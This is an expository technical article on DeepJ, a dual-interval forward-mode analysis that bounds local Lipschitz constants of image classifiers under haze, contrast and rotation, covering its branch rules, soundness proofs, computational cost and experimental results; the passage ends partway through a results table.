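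An inclusion is enough for an upper bound, because the largest norm in a set is at least the largest norm in any of its subsets. In the example, the interval [0, 2] gives a Lipschitz bound of 2, which is sound but twice the true constant. In *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification*, Chen, Magron and colleagues (2021) use the same fact in a method based on polynomial optimisation. They describe the slope s of ReLU at input x by the inequalities s(s − 1) ≤ 0, xs ≥ 0 and x(s − 1) ≥ 0, which force s to be 1 for positive x and 0 for negative x, and allow any value in [0, 1] at x = 0. They prove that the largest Jacobian norm these slopes allow is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

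Computing the exact constant requires the chain rule to return exactly the Clarke Jacobian. Jordan and Dimakis prove that it does so for ReLU networks in general position. Roughly, a network is in general position if the surfaces on which different neurons switch on or off intersect only as randomly placed surfaces would. The network 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) violates this condition because both of its neurons switch at x = 0. Such networks are rare because the weights that produce them form a set of measure zero. DeepJ does not need the condition because it computes only an upper bound.

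### The rule for a branch

DeepJ treats a kinked function as a program branch that returns f₁(x) if g(x) > c and f₂(x) otherwise, where g is called the guard. ReLU is the branch that returns x if x > 0 and 0 otherwise.

At a single point, the Clarke Jacobian of the branch is that of f₁ if the guard exceeds c, and that of f₂ if the guard is below c. If the guard equals c, it lies in the convex hull of the two. Over a region, the guard has an interval of possible values, and the rule becomes:

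- If the guard's interval lies entirely above c, evaluate only f₁.
- If it lies entirely below c, evaluate only f₂.
- If it contains c, evaluate both, and return the smallest dual interval that contains both results.

The derivative of the guard plays no part, since the guard only selects a side.

For a ReLU neuron whose input is the dual interval [l, u] + [p, q]ε, the rule gives:

| Input values | Output values | Output derivatives |
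|---|---|---|
| l > 0 | [l, u] | [p, q] |
| u < 0 | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |
| l ≤ 0 ≤ u | [0, u] | smallest interval containing 0 and [p, q] |

A neuron in the last row is undecided because its input interval [l, u] contains zero, so its slope may be 0 or 1. If the derivative of its input lies in [2, 3], the derivative of its output lies in [0, 3]. Multiplying [2, 3] by the Clarke slopes [0, 1] gives the same interval. For the neuron's output value, the general branch rule would return [l, u], the smallest interval containing both 0 and [l, u]. But ReLU never decreases, so applying it to the endpoints gives the tighter interval [0, u].

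An undecided neuron widens the derivative interval without raising its largest possible magnitude, but the wider interval can lead to a larger bound when the next layer subtracts one such interval from another. Suppose the inputs to two ReLUs have derivatives in [2, 3]. If both neurons are active throughout the region, the difference of their outputs has a derivative in [−1, 1]. If both are undecided, each output's interval widens to [0, 3], and the difference has a derivative in [−3, 3].

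For min and max, DeepJ compares the value intervals of the two arguments. The minimum of [0, 2] + [1, 1]ε and [3, 4] + [5, 5]ε is the first argument, because every value in [0, 2] is below every value in [3, 4]. If the second argument has values in [1, 4] instead, either argument could be smaller, so the result is [0, 2] + [1, 5]ε. Max pooling, a network layer that keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, applies max repeatedly.

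The guard can also narrow the region on each side. For example, a function might return x² if x > 0 and 0 otherwise, with x in [−3, 1]. The first side applies only to x in [0, 1], where the slope of x² lies in [0, 2]. The other side has slope 0, so the combined range is still [0, 2] and the bound is 2, which is exact. Without narrowing, the slope of x² would range over [−6, 2] and the bound would be 6.

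DeepJ's rules narrow the region only if the guard tests a single input variable. For other guards, both branches use the whole region, because no algorithm can find the best narrowing for every guard. The rules never narrow the derivative intervals, because a dual interval does not record which derivatives occur at which values.

### When the rule is valid

The branch rule can give a false bound if the function jumps. For example, a branch that returns 1 if x > 0 and 0 otherwise has a derivative of zero on both sides, so the rule would give a Lipschitz constant of 0 for x in [−1, 1]. But the function has no finite Lipschitz constant on this interval, because its output changes by 1 over an arbitrarily short distance.

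Laurel and colleagues therefore require the two sides to agree wherever the guard equals c. ReLU meets this condition because x and 0 are equal at x = 0, and min and max meet it because they switch branches exactly where their two arguments are equal. Each side must also be piecewise differentiable, meaning it is continuous and, near every point, made up of finitely many differentiable pieces. Branches may therefore contain further branches, provided each one meets the condition.

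The guard must also be continuous, a condition missing from the published theorem. Suppose the guard is 1 for x > 0 and −1 otherwise, and the threshold c is 0. The guard never equals 0, so the agreement condition holds trivially. But a branch that uses this guard to choose between the constants 1 and 0 still jumps at x = 0.

No algorithm can check the agreement condition for every program. Laurel and colleagues derive this from Daniel Richardson's 1969 theorem that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary expression built from elementary functions, such as sines and exponentials, is zero everywhere. An algorithm that could check any branch could decide this by checking a branch whose two sides are the expression and the constant 0, with a guard that equals the threshold at every input.

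The programmer, or a separate analysis that succeeds only in some cases, must therefore show that the two sides of a branch agree where they meet. Earlier work either used automated solvers to check particular programs or allowed only built-in operators such as min, max, ReLU and absolute value. These operators always satisfy the condition, so a standard ReLU network needs no check. A hand-written branch with an undetected discontinuity would invalidate the bound.

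Other failures are easy to detect. The logarithm has no derivative at 0, and √(−ReLU(x)) at x = 1 would require the square root of −1. In such cases, and when a divisor's interval contains zero, the analysis returns ⊤ ("top"), the set of all matrices of the right size. Any larger expression that contains the undefined part also evaluates to ⊤, so the final Lipschitz bound is infinite.

### Soundness and equivalence

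Laurel and colleagues define an interval Clarke Jacobian by recursion on the structure of the function. For example, the interval Clarke Jacobian of a sum is the interval sum of its two terms' interval Clarke Jacobians. They then prove two theorems about it, both of which assume the conditions above.

By the soundness theorem, the interval Clarke Jacobian over a box X contains the true Clarke Jacobian at every point x in X. Laurel and colleagues prove this by induction, starting with constants and input variables, for which the two Jacobians are equal. The containment argument from the previous section still applies to sums, products, quotients and smooth functions, with the Clarke inclusions replacing the ordinary rules of calculus.

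For a branch, the proof splits on the guard's value at x. If it exceeds c, only f₁ matters at x, and the analysis has evaluated f₁ whether or not it could decide the guard over the whole box. If it equals c, the guard's interval contains c, so the analysis has evaluated both sides. The smallest interval matrix containing both results also contains their convex hull, because an interval matrix is a convex set. Narrowing the region does not invalidate the bound, since x always remains in the part belonging to its own side.

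Soundness and the theorem of Jordan and Dimakis together imply that the largest norm of any matrix in the interval matrix is at least the true Lipschitz constant.

The equivalence theorem states that running one forward pass over dual intervals for each input, with each pass supplying a column, gives exactly the interval Clarke Jacobian. This needs proof because, for functions with kinks, computing one column at a time can miss slopes. For example, min(|x₁|, |x₂|) is 0 along both axes, so at the origin its slopes in x₁ and x₂ are both 0. Yet at nearby points where 0 < |x₁| < |x₂|, the slope in x₁ is 1 or −1, and the Clarke Jacobian at the origin contains these slopes.

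In the forward pass over dual intervals for x₁, the branch of the absolute value is undecided at 0, so its slope is the interval [−1, 1]. The branch of the minimum is undecided too, so the pass returns the smallest interval containing [−1, 1] and 0, which is [−1, 1]. The pass for x₂ gives the same interval, and together the two intervals contain the whole Clarke Jacobian.

The proof of equivalence is again by induction. The value parts are identical in every pass, so each pass evaluates the same sides of every branch. The remaining rules act on each column separately, so assembling the columns at the end gives the same matrix as applying the recursive definition to all columns at once.

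### A worked example: contrast on two pixels

Laurel and colleagues illustrate the method with the tanh network from the haze example, but with contrast, including its clipping step, in place of haze:

p = max(0, min(1, (x − 0.5α)/(1 − α)))

The pixels are 0.95 and 0.2, and α lies in [0, 0.1]. For the first pixel, the quotient rule gives the dual interval [0.9, 1.05] + [0.4, 0.62]ε before clipping. The value interval extends past 1, so the minimum with 1 could be either the pixel value or the constant 1. The constant has derivative 0, so the derivative interval widens to [0, 0.62], the smallest interval containing 0 and [0.4, 0.62]. The maximum with 0 changes nothing, because the values stay above 0. For the second pixel, each comparison has only one possible outcome.

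The rest of the run uses only the rules for smooth functions. The published figures, to about two decimals, are:

| Quantity | Values | Derivatives with respect to α |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ | [0.9, 1] | [0, 0.62] |
| p₂ | [0.15, 0.22] | [−0.43, −0.25] |
| p₁ + p₂ | [1.05, 1.22] | [−0.43, 0.37] |
| p₁ − p₂ | [0.67, 0.85] | [0.25, 1.05] |
| h₁ = tanh(p₁ + p₂) | [0.78, 0.84] | [−0.17, 0.14] |
| h₂ = tanh(p₁ − p₂) | [0.59, 0.69] | [0.13, 0.68] |
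| y₁ = tanh(h₁ + h₂) | [0.88, 0.91] | [−0.01, 0.19] |
| y₂ = tanh(h₁ − h₂) | [0.09, 0.24] | [−0.84, 0.012] |

The ℓ∞ bound on the local Lipschitz constant is 0.84, the largest magnitude in the last column. This is roughly twice the true constant, which is about 0.43.

Part of the excess comes from the undecided minimum. The first pixel reaches 1 only at α = 0.1, the end of the range, so clipping never changes it. If the analysis could establish this, the derivative of p₁ would stay in [0.4, 0.62] and the final bound would be 0.69. Over a wider range, such as α up to 0.2, the pixel does stop brightening partway through, so the analysis must include the slope 0.

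Most of the remaining excess comes from the formula for contrast, in which α appears twice. If the quotient is written as 0.5 + (x − 0.5)/(1 − α), α appears only once, and interval arithmetic gives the exact range of the quotient's derivative. This change alone lowers the bound to 0.67, although the minimum is still undecided because the value interval now ends exactly at 1.

Because the minimum is undecided, the analysis also can't tell whether y₂ rises or falls. If an entry of the interval Jacobian excludes zero, the function has no local maximum or minimum in the interior of the region. Here both entries contain zero, so the analysis can't rule one out. The true derivative of y₂ stays between about −0.43 and −0.38. If the minimum were decided, the computed interval for this derivative would be entirely negative, proving that y₂ falls throughout the region.

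### Which functions the analysis covers

DeepJ accepts any combination of these operations that has no recursion or unbounded loops, including fully connected and convolutional networks and the image filters that come before them.

Among the filters, rotation uses the widest range of operations. To find the brightness of a pixel in the rotated image, the program locates the corresponding point in the original using the sine and cosine of the angle. That point usually falls between four pixels, so bilinear interpolation averages them, giving nearer pixels more weight. As the angle changes, the point can cross into a neighbouring square with a different set of four pixels, so the program needs a branch. The two averages agree on the shared edge because only the two pixels on that edge have weight there.

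The slope can still change at the edge. Along a row of pixels with brightness 0, 1 and 0.4, the interpolated brightness rises by 1 per pixel width and then falls by 0.6. At the middle pixel, the Clarke Jacobian with respect to position is [−0.6, 1]. If the range of angles lets the point lie on either side of that pixel, the branch rule encloses both slopes.

Earlier tools for networks could not analyse such a filter together with the network it feeds. According to Laurel and colleagues, the exact solver of Jordan and Dimakis and a 2020 tool called ProLip both require piecewise linear functions, which excludes sines and division by 1 − α. RecurJac, a 2019 tool for bounding network Jacobians, accepts other activations but not division or the product of two varying quantities, and it works only on fully connected networks. Haze is easier to handle than contrast or rotation because it is affine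 in α for a fixed image, so a network tool could in principle treat it as one more layer.

In 2011, Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama analysed general programs with kinks by first replacing the programs with smooth approximations. DeepJ avoids this limitation by bounding the original function. Its experiments cover haze, contrast and rotation separately, as well as haze followed by rotation, contrast followed by rotation, and contrast followed by haze. Each pair has two perturbation parameters, so the interval Jacobian has two columns.

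Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) extend the argument for generality beyond images in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*. They point out that a single language for differentiable programs can express a neural network, an image filter and a solver for differential equations, so one analysis can cover a program that combines them. DeepJ's language excludes unbounded loops, so a solver written in it would have to run for a bounded number of steps.

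## What does the computation cost, and when is forward mode the right direction?

A function with m inputs needs m forward passes, one for each column of the interval Jacobian. The passes are independent, and DeepJ runs them in parallel. The value part is the same in every pass, so a program needs to compute it only once, as Laurel and colleagues note. It can then carry m sets of derivative intervals through the network alongside the values.

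A backward computation also begins by bounding the value of every neuron, but then fills the matrix row by row, with one pass per output. A classifier with ten classes needs ten backward passes, however many inputs it has.

### One parameter or every pixel

In an affine layer, values and derivatives each go through two matrix products, one for the centres of the intervals and one for the radii. A sweep that carries one set of derivative intervals through the network therefore takes about as much computation as carrying the values. The table compares forward and reverse mode by counting these sweeps for two standard image sets with ten classes each. MNIST contains handwritten digits of 28 × 28 grey pixels, and CIFAR-10 contains photographs of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel.

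| Derivatives with respect to | Inputs | Forward sweeps | Backward sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haze level | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| MNIST pixels | 784 | 1 + 784 = 785 | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| CIFAR-10 colour values | 3,072 | 1 + 3,072 = 3,073 | 1 + 10 = 11 |

For haze, forward mode takes less than a fifth of the work of reverse mode. For all the pixels, forward mode takes about 71 times as much work as reverse mode on MNIST and 279 times as much on CIFAR-10. The two modes take the same amount of work when the function has as many inputs as outputs.

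These counts assume that all forward passes share one computation of the value part. Without sharing, each pass repeats that computation, and the total for MNIST rises from 785 to 1,568. *Extracting Exact Lie Derivatives Without Backpropagation* derives the same pattern for ordinary dual numbers and networks with one output. For wide layers, k separate passes take about k times as many operations as reverse mode, or about (k + 1)/2 times as many if they share the value part.

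Forward mode needs less memory than reverse mode because a pass can discard each layer's values once it has computed the next layer's. A backward pass needs the slopes of every layer, so the program must store or recompute them. The same paper considers a network with 64 neurons per hidden layer, running on a device with memory for 2,048 numbers. A forward pass needs space for 256 numbers at any depth, but a reverse pass that stores every activation exceeds the available memory beyond 33 layers. Intervals double both requirements. Reverse mode was still faster in the paper's three microcontroller experiments, which compared it with dual-number passes run one after another.

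### Two different questions

The rows of the table differ in which constant they compute, as well as in how much computation it takes. A constant with respect to haze bounds the change in the output as the image moves along a single path from clear to foggy, whereas a constant with respect to all pixels bounds the change when every pixel may vary independently, as it could under random noise or a deliberate attack.

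In the two-pixel tanh network from the haze example, the derivatives of y₂ with respect to the two pixels are −0.257 and 0.898 at zero haze. If each pixel can change at a rate of up to 1 in either direction, y₂ can change at a rate of up to 0.257 + 0.898 = 1.155. This maximum occurs when the first pixel darkens and the second brightens. Haze instead brightens both, at rates of 0.05 and 0.8, so y₂ changes at a rate of −0.257 × 0.05 + 0.898 × 0.8 = 0.705.

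A haze constant of 0.705 therefore guarantees nothing against noise. A pixel constant does give a guarantee against haze if its region contains all the hazy images, but a weaker one. Multiplying the pixel constant, 1.155, by the fastest rate at which haze changes a pixel, 0.8, gives 0.92 per unit of haze, which is 31% above the true rate.

Laurel and colleagues designed DeepJ for problems with one or two perturbation parameters, where forward mode needs the fewest passes. Bounding a Lipschitz constant over all pixels takes fewer passes in reverse mode.

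### The price of each operation

Multiplying two dual intervals takes three interval products, each of which requires four ordinary multiplications. Laurel and colleagues count 12 multiplications and two additions for each multiplication in the original program. The other arithmetic operations also require a fixed multiple of the original computation.

Most operations in a network require less computation than this because the weights are constants. An affine layer takes four matrix-vector products, compared with one for evaluating it at a single point.

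Branches can increase the computation by much more than a constant factor. An ordinary run follows one side of each branch, but the interval analysis evaluates both sides of an undecided one. With k levels of nested undecided branches, it evaluates up to 2ᵏ innermost expressions, which is more than a million at 20 levels. Even a short program can have this many paths if each side of a branch calls the same branching function on a different argument. For ordinary dual numbers, the overhead of a forward pass is typically only two to three times the computation needed to evaluate the function.

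A ReLU layer avoids this growth because the analysis merges the two sides at each neuron before continuing. The sides are x and 0, which require no further computation, so an undecided neuron needs only a comparison and a merge. A layer of 1,000 undecided neurons requires 1,000 merges, although up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons may be possible. Min, max and max pooling work the same way. Merging loosens the bound, however, because it discards information about which combinations can occur.

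Image rotation lies in between. If the range of angles lets a point fall in any of five squares of the pixel grid, the analysis performs five interpolations and merges the results. A wider range of angles reaches more squares and so takes longer to analyse.

### The direction also changes the bound

With ordinary matrices, (AB)C equals A(BC), so forward and reverse mode return the same Jacobian up to rounding. Interval matrices do not obey this law. Let A be the row (1, −1), B the column (1, 1), and C the interval [0, 1]:

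- (AB)C = (1 − 1) · [0, 1] = [0, 0]
- A(BC) = [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]

The second order copies the interval C into two entries and then subtracts the copies as if they could differ.

These matrices describe a small ReLU network. The input x ranges over [−1, 1], and the first layer computes h = ReLU(x), whose slope is undecided because x can be negative or positive. The next layer computes ReLU(h + 1) and ReLU(h + 2), both active, and the output is the first minus the second. The output is always −1, so its derivative is 0. A backward pass returns exactly 0 because it cancels the two output weights before it reaches the undecided slope. A forward pass reaches that slope first, so it subtracts two copies of the interval [0, 1] and returns [−1, 1].

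Forward mode can also give a tighter bound. Let h₁ = ReLU(x + 2) and h₂ = ReLU(2 − x), both active, and let the output be ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 3), which always equals 1. Interval arithmetic bounds the input of this last neuron by [−1, 3], so the neuron may or may not be active, and its slope is bounded by [0, 1]. A forward pass adds the hidden neurons' derivatives, 1 and −1, to get 0, which stays 0 when multiplied by [0, 1]. A backward pass carries [0, 1] to each hidden neuron separately, then adds [0, 1] and [−1, 0] to get [−1, 1].

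On the haze example, the two directions differ less. The forward pass bounded the derivative of y₁ within [−0.0535, −0.0304]. Multiplying backwards with the same slope ranges gives [−0.062, −0.021], which is nearly twice as wide. The Lipschitz bound comes from y₂ and rises only from 0.7505 to 0.755. Both enclosures are sound, so a program with time to run both directions can intersect the two intervals for each entry.

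The equivalence theorem for DeepJ is consistent with this, because its recursive definition also builds the Jacobian of each expression from the Jacobians of its arguments and so multiplies in the forward order.

### A backward interval algorithm

The algorithm of Gründler and colleagues is a current example of the backward order. They work with tail networks, where the tail network of a layer is the part of the network from that layer to the output. The algorithm encloses the Jacobian of each tail network in turn, beginning with the shortest:

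1. Pass the input box forward through the network with interval arithmetic, and record the interval of inputs to each neuron.
2. Enclose the slope of each activation over its interval. For each hidden layer, place these slope intervals on the diagonal of a matrix D.
3. Start with J equal to the last weight matrix, which is the exact Jacobian of the shortest tail network.
4. Move back one layer at a time, replacing J by J · D · W, where W is the weight matrix that feeds the layer of D.

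After the final step, J encloses the Jacobian of the whole network at every point in the box. J always has one row per output, so the cost depends on the number of outputs.

The algorithm accepts any differentiable activation for which the user can supply interval enclosures of the function and its slope. The experiments on derivatives use tanh, and ReLU appears only in the experiments on function values.

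The local Lipschitz constant, the largest row sum of magnitudes in J, is a by-product. Gründler and colleagues want proven bounds on integrals of a network and its derivatives, for instance to measure how far a network's approximate solution to a differential equation is from satisfying it. They divide the domain into boxes, bound the integrand on each, and repeatedly split the boxes that contribute most to the error. They can use the local Lipschitz constant to choose how finely to split a box, instead of relying on a global estimate that may be far too high.

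The experiments use one or two input dimensions and networks of up to 200 hidden neurons. When the method halves a box along every axis, d inputs produce 2ᵈ smaller boxes. That means two boxes for a haze level and four for haze combined with rotation, but 784 pixels would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, which is too many to process.

Gründler and colleagues prove that if a ReLU network has the same active neurons at every corner of a box, it has the same active neurons throughout the box and is affine there. This also provides a shortcut for a single parameter such as haze level, whose range has only two ends. Because haze is affine in its parameter, if the same neurons are active at both ends, the network's derivative with respect to haze level is constant between them, and one ordinary dual-number pass gives the exact local constant.

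### What floating-point soundness adds

The soundness proofs assume exact arithmetic. Outward rounding, which moves lower endpoints down and upper endpoints up, keeps the intervals valid on a computer, but it makes them slightly wider and the analysis slower.

DeepJ's optional sound mode also covers rounding in the analysed program itself. According to Laurel and colleagues, its result contains every output the program could produce under different rounding modes and orders of operations. The order matters because floating-point addition is not associative. In standard double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may add the terms of a long sum in different orders, so the same network can return slightly different scores on two machines.

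A Lipschitz bound describes the ideal function, not its rounded version. Rounding can make a score jump slightly between two neighbouring inputs, and the ratio of that jump to the even smaller distance between them can be very large. A guarantee for the deployed network should therefore subtract the possible rounding error from g, the gap between the top two class scores, before computing g/(2L).

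### Graphics processors and array frameworks

The published version of DeepJ runs in parallel on CPU cores. Laurel and colleagues expected it to be easy to move to GPUs, and suggested that a GPU version could help train networks to withstand rotation and changes in contrast.

A program can run one pass instead of m by placing the m columns of derivative centres in one matrix, C′, and the radii in another, R′. The affine rule then requires two matrix products per layer, WC′ and |W|R′, which GPUs compute efficiently. But all the columns must be in memory at once. For 784 inputs and a layer of 1,000 neurons, the two matrices hold about 1.6 million numbers.

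PyTorch and JAX already include forward-mode differentiation, as torch.func.jvp and jax.jvp, but these functions compute derivatives at a point. Applying them to a program written in interval arithmetic does not give the dual-interval method, because they would differentiate the endpoints of each interval instead of enclosing the derivatives inside it. For example, the exact range of x² on [−1, 1] is [0, 1]. Increasing the upper end of the input interval changes the upper endpoint of the range at a rate of 2 and the lower endpoint at a rate of 0. The interval between these rates, [0, 2], does not contain the slope of −2 at x = −1.

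An implementation in these frameworks therefore has to carry the derivative intervals explicitly. It also has to account for rounding error separately, because standard matrix routines do not round outward.

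## How tight and how fast was it on real networks?

Laurel and colleagues tested DeepJ on image classifiers with up to about 62,000 neurons, using a single 14-core CPU. For the largest network, DeepJ bounded the local Lipschitz constant under haze for 100 photographs in about 15 seconds. Its bounds were often orders of magnitude smaller than those from the one method it was compared with, but many were still too large to guarantee anything about a visible change in an image.

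### Networks, images and perturbations

Laurel and colleagues trained six ReLU networks, using three architectures on each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The neuron counts below follow from the layer sizes in their appendix.

| Network | Layers | Neurons (MNIST, CIFAR-10) | Test accuracy (MNIST, CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 7 fully connected | 2,000, 2,000 | 98.34%, 56.71% |
| Medium convolutional | 2 convolutional, 2 fully connected | 4,800, 6,300 | 98.95%, 67.26% |
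| Large convolutional | 4 convolutional, 3 fully connected | 48,000, 62,000 | 99.50%, 79.58% |

The training procedure was a standard one, with no step to keep the Lipschitz constants small.

Each analysed function perturbs an image, rescales its pixels and runs the network. The rescaling divides by the standard deviation of the data set's pixel values, which multiplies every derivative by about 3.2 on MNIST and by up to 5.0 on CIFAR-10.

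For haze and contrast, the parameter α ranged from 0 to one of 17 maxima between 0.00006 and 0.63. For rotation, the ranges went from ±0.0018° to ±18°. Each published bound is an average over 100 correctly classified test images, ten from each class. The experiments on pairs of perturbations used 10 images, one from each class, and both parameters had ranges of the same width, up to 0.2.

### Splitting the range

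Input splitting cuts the range of a parameter into equal pieces, bounds the Lipschitz constant on each piece and keeps the largest bound. The result is sound because every point of the range lies in some piece. It is usually tighter than a single bound for the whole range, because narrower intervals leave fewer neurons undecided.

Laurel and colleagues ran DeepJ with the input range split into 1, 2, 5, 9 and 25 pieces. The bounds got smaller as the number of pieces grew, and were much smaller with 25 pieces than with no split. Splitting a haze range of 0 to 0.63 into 25 pieces, for example, makes each piece about 0.025 wide.

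DeepJ splits each parameter's range separately, so dividing two ranges into nine pieces each gives 81 boxes. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of parameters, so splitting is practical only when there are very few.

### The baseline

No existing tool could analyse these combinations of perturbation and network, so Laurel and colleagues built a baseline that multiplies three constants:

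- the local Lipschitz constant of the perturbation, computed with DeepJ
- the global constant of the pixel rescaling
- an upper bound on the global constant of the network, obtained by multiplying the norms of its layers.

The first constant has to be local because contrast has no global one: its slope grows without limit as α approaches 1.

The product is a sound bound because each stage can magnify a change by at most its own constant. Only the first factor depends on the region, and under haze it stays the same for any image with a black pixel, because a black pixel brightens at a rate of 1 at every haze level. The baseline therefore gives such an image the same bound whether the haze range is narrow or wide. DeepJ's bound grows with the range, so its advantage under haze is greatest for narrow ranges.

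### Running times

The table gives median times, in seconds, to analyse 100 images on the large CIFAR-10 network.

| Method | Haze | Contrast | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJ, unsplit | 14.7 | 14.7 | 83.7 |
| DeepJ, 2 pieces | 29.1 | 29.2 | 167.0 |
| DeepJ, 5 pieces | 71.9 | 72.0 | 211.3 |
| DeepJ, 9 pieces | 130.3 | 131.2 | 339.3 |
| DeepJ, 25 pieces | 360.9 | 357.6 | 880.6 |
| Baseline | 0.06 | 0.07 | 66.2 |

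An unsplit run for haze or contrast takes about 0.15 seconds per image, and the time grows almost in proportion to the number of pieces. Smaller networks are faster. For haze, 100 CIFAR-10 images take 4.3 seconds on the fully connected network and 0.9 seconds on the medium convolutional one.

For rotation, most of the time goes into bounding the derivative of the rotation itself. This step takes nearly all of the baseline's 66 seconds, and the full analysis takes 84 seconds. On the medium CIFAR-10 network, which is a tenth the size, the full analysis still takes 70 seconds.

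Laurel and colleagues observed that the analysis slows sharply when the angle range exceeds about ±0.1 radians (±6°), because wide ranges create extra branches. Splitting a wide range into pieces can therefore save time as well as tighten the bound. On the large CIFAR-10 network, the slowest rotation run took 735 seconds without splitting and 475 seconds with five pieces.

Pairs of perturbations need two passes per box. On the same network, with one box, 10 images took a median of about 50 seconds for either pair that included rotation and 9 seconds for contrast followed by haze. With 81 boxes, these times rose to about 700 and 224 seconds. The time for contrast and haze rose only 25-fold, probably because 10 images are too few to keep 14 cores evenly busy and splitting creates more independent tasks.

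All these times are for the version of DeepJ that assumes exact arithmetic. The rounding-sound version took 2.8 to 4.1 times as long. Its bounds differed from the exact-arithmetic bounds by at most 2.84 parts in 100 billion, across three of the networks and all six perturbations and pairs. Laurel and colleagues compared the two versions only on unsplit runs. At the measured overhead, a rounding-sound haze analysis of 100 images on the large CIFAR-10 network would take about 50 seconds instead of 15.

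### Far below the baseline, but still very large

DeepJ's bound was smaller than the baseline's in every experiment, often by orders of magnitude. This comparison measures only relative tightness, so DeepJ's bound could still be far above the true constant if the baseline's is very loose.

Laurel and colleagues plotted their bounds on logarithmic scales. The table lists the lowest and highest powers of ten marked on each plot, so it gives the bounds only to within about an order of magnitude.

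| Network | Haze | Contrast | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 10³ to 10⁹ | 10⁵ to 10⁹ | 10⁶ to 10¹¹ |
| MNIST, medium convolutional | 10² to 10⁵ | 10⁴ to 10⁶ | 10⁵ to 10⁷ |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 10² to 10¹⁰ | 10⁵ to 10¹¹ | 10⁶ to 10¹² |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 10³ to 10⁹ | 10⁴ to 10⁹ | 10⁸ to 10¹¹ |
| CIFAR-10, medium convolutional | 10¹ to 10⁵ | 10² to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10⁷ |
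| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁵ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁹ to 10¹² |

The highest values in the plots may come from the baseline, which is also plotted. DeepJ produces the lowest bounds on narrow ranges split into many pieces, because its bounds grow with the range and shrink with splitting. For rotation on the large CIFAR-10 network, even these lowest bounds are around a billion.

Depth seems to matter more than the number of neurons. The fully connected network has 2,000 neurons and seven layers, and its plots extend to far higher values than those of the medium convolutional network, which has more neurons but only four layers.

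Averaging also makes the published values sensitive to outliers. If one image in 100 has a bound of 10⁹ and the rest have bounds of 10⁵, the average is about 10⁷, a hundred times the typical bound.

The bounds for haze followed by rotation and for contrast followed by rotation are nearly identical, because the rotation entry makes up nearly all of each row sum in the interval Jacobian. The single constant therefore doesn't show how sensitive the network is to haze or contrast. It also depends on the unit of the angle, since measuring in degrees instead of radians would divide the rotation entry by about 57.

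Keeping the entries separate avoids both problems. If the haze entry is at most A and the rotation entry at most B, a logit changes by at most A times the change in haze plus B times the change in angle.

### What a bound of 10⁵ or 10⁹ certifies

If the top two logits differ by 10, the formula g/(2L) guarantees the prediction for perturbations smaller than 10/(2L):

- For L = 50, the safe distance is 0.1. Under haze, a black pixel could brighten by a tenth of the full scale.
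- For L = 10⁵, the safe distance is 0.00005. A black pixel could brighten by about one eightieth of a single grey level in an ordinary 8-bit image, so after rounding the image would not change at all.
- For L = 10⁹, the safe distance is 0.000000005. If the parameter is a rotation angle in radians, the corner of a CIFAR-10 image would move by about a ten-millionth of a pixel.

With the same logit gap, guaranteeing that the prediction won't change under rotations of up to 1° would require a bound of about 290 per radian. The lowest rotation bounds for the large CIFAR-10 network are millions of times higher. The narrowest range tested for that network was ±0.00003 radians, and a bound of 10⁹ per radian guarantees the prediction over only about one six-thousandth of that range.

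A low bound on a narrow range doesn't help much either, because the guarantee holds only within that range. On the medium CIFAR-10 network, the haze bounds go down to about 10, which gives a safe distance of 0.5 in the formula. But if the bound was computed for haze levels up to 0.00006, the guarantee only extends to 0.00006.

Using every piece's bound, instead of only the largest, could give longer certificates. A logit's change over the whole range is at most the sum of each piece's bound times its width. Suppose two pieces of width 0.05 have bounds of 10 and 100. The larger bound alone allows a change of 100 × 0.1 = 10, while the sum allows 0.5 + 5 = 5.5. DeepJ reports the maximum because a Lipschitz constant must hold on every piece, including the steepest.

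Lipschitz bounds can also help compare networks before deployment, since a network with a smaller constant is often preferable. Very loose bounds make this comparison risky. If one network's bound is twice its true constant and another's is a thousand times too high, the ranking may reflect how loose the bounds are more than how the true constants compare.

### Missing comparisons

None of the experiments compared a bound with the exact constant, so they do not measure how much DeepJ overestimates. Haze is affine in its parameter, so the exact solver of Jordan and Dimakis should have made a comparison possible on a small ReLU network. Sampled gradients could have put a limit on the overestimate even for the largest network.

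Later work shows that the overestimate can be very large. In *A General Construction for Abstract Interpretation*, Laurel, Yang and colleagues (2022) replaced intervals with zonotopes, which record how quantities vary together, and reported bounds up to 11,850 times more precise than an interval-based tool's. In *Synthesizing Precise Static Analyzers for Automatic Differentiation*, Laurel, Qian and colleagues (2023) then improved on a zonotope analysis by a factor of up to 2,750 on their largest convolutional network. Since the tighter bounds are also sound, the looser bounds must have exceeded the true constants by at least these factors in the most extreme cases.

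The DeepJ experiments also do not test everything the method allows. They cover only ReLU networks, the ℓ∞ norm and one or two perturbation parameters, and do not include a bound on the constant with respect to all the pixels. The results lack a count of how many predictions the bounds would certify at a given level of haze, contrast or rotation, which would have made the bounds' practical value easier to judge.

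### Ruling out stationary points

The second task was to find ranges with no stationary points, which are points where the Clarke Jacobian contains the zero matrix. A range has none if at least one entry of its interval Jacobian excludes zero. For a single parameter such as haze, a peak or trough in a logit is a stationary point of that logit.

This check needs only the sign of a derivative, so it can succeed even if the Lipschitz bound is large. If the computed interval for the derivative runs from 1 to 10⁶, the Lipschitz bound is poor, but the logit must rise throughout the input range. Its lowest and highest values are then at the two ends of that range, and two ordinary evaluations of the network give them exactly.

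Laurel and colleagues applied the test to 100 correctly classified images per network. For each image they tried a series of ranges, with widths from 0.63 down to 0.000011, and proceeded as follows:

1. Split the range into 25 equal pieces.
2. Compute the interval Jacobian on each piece.
3. Keep the pieces where the derivative of the correct class's logit excludes zero, and add up their widths.
4. After trying every range, record the largest total.

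The averages over the 100 images were:

| Network | Haze | Contrast | Rotation (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|
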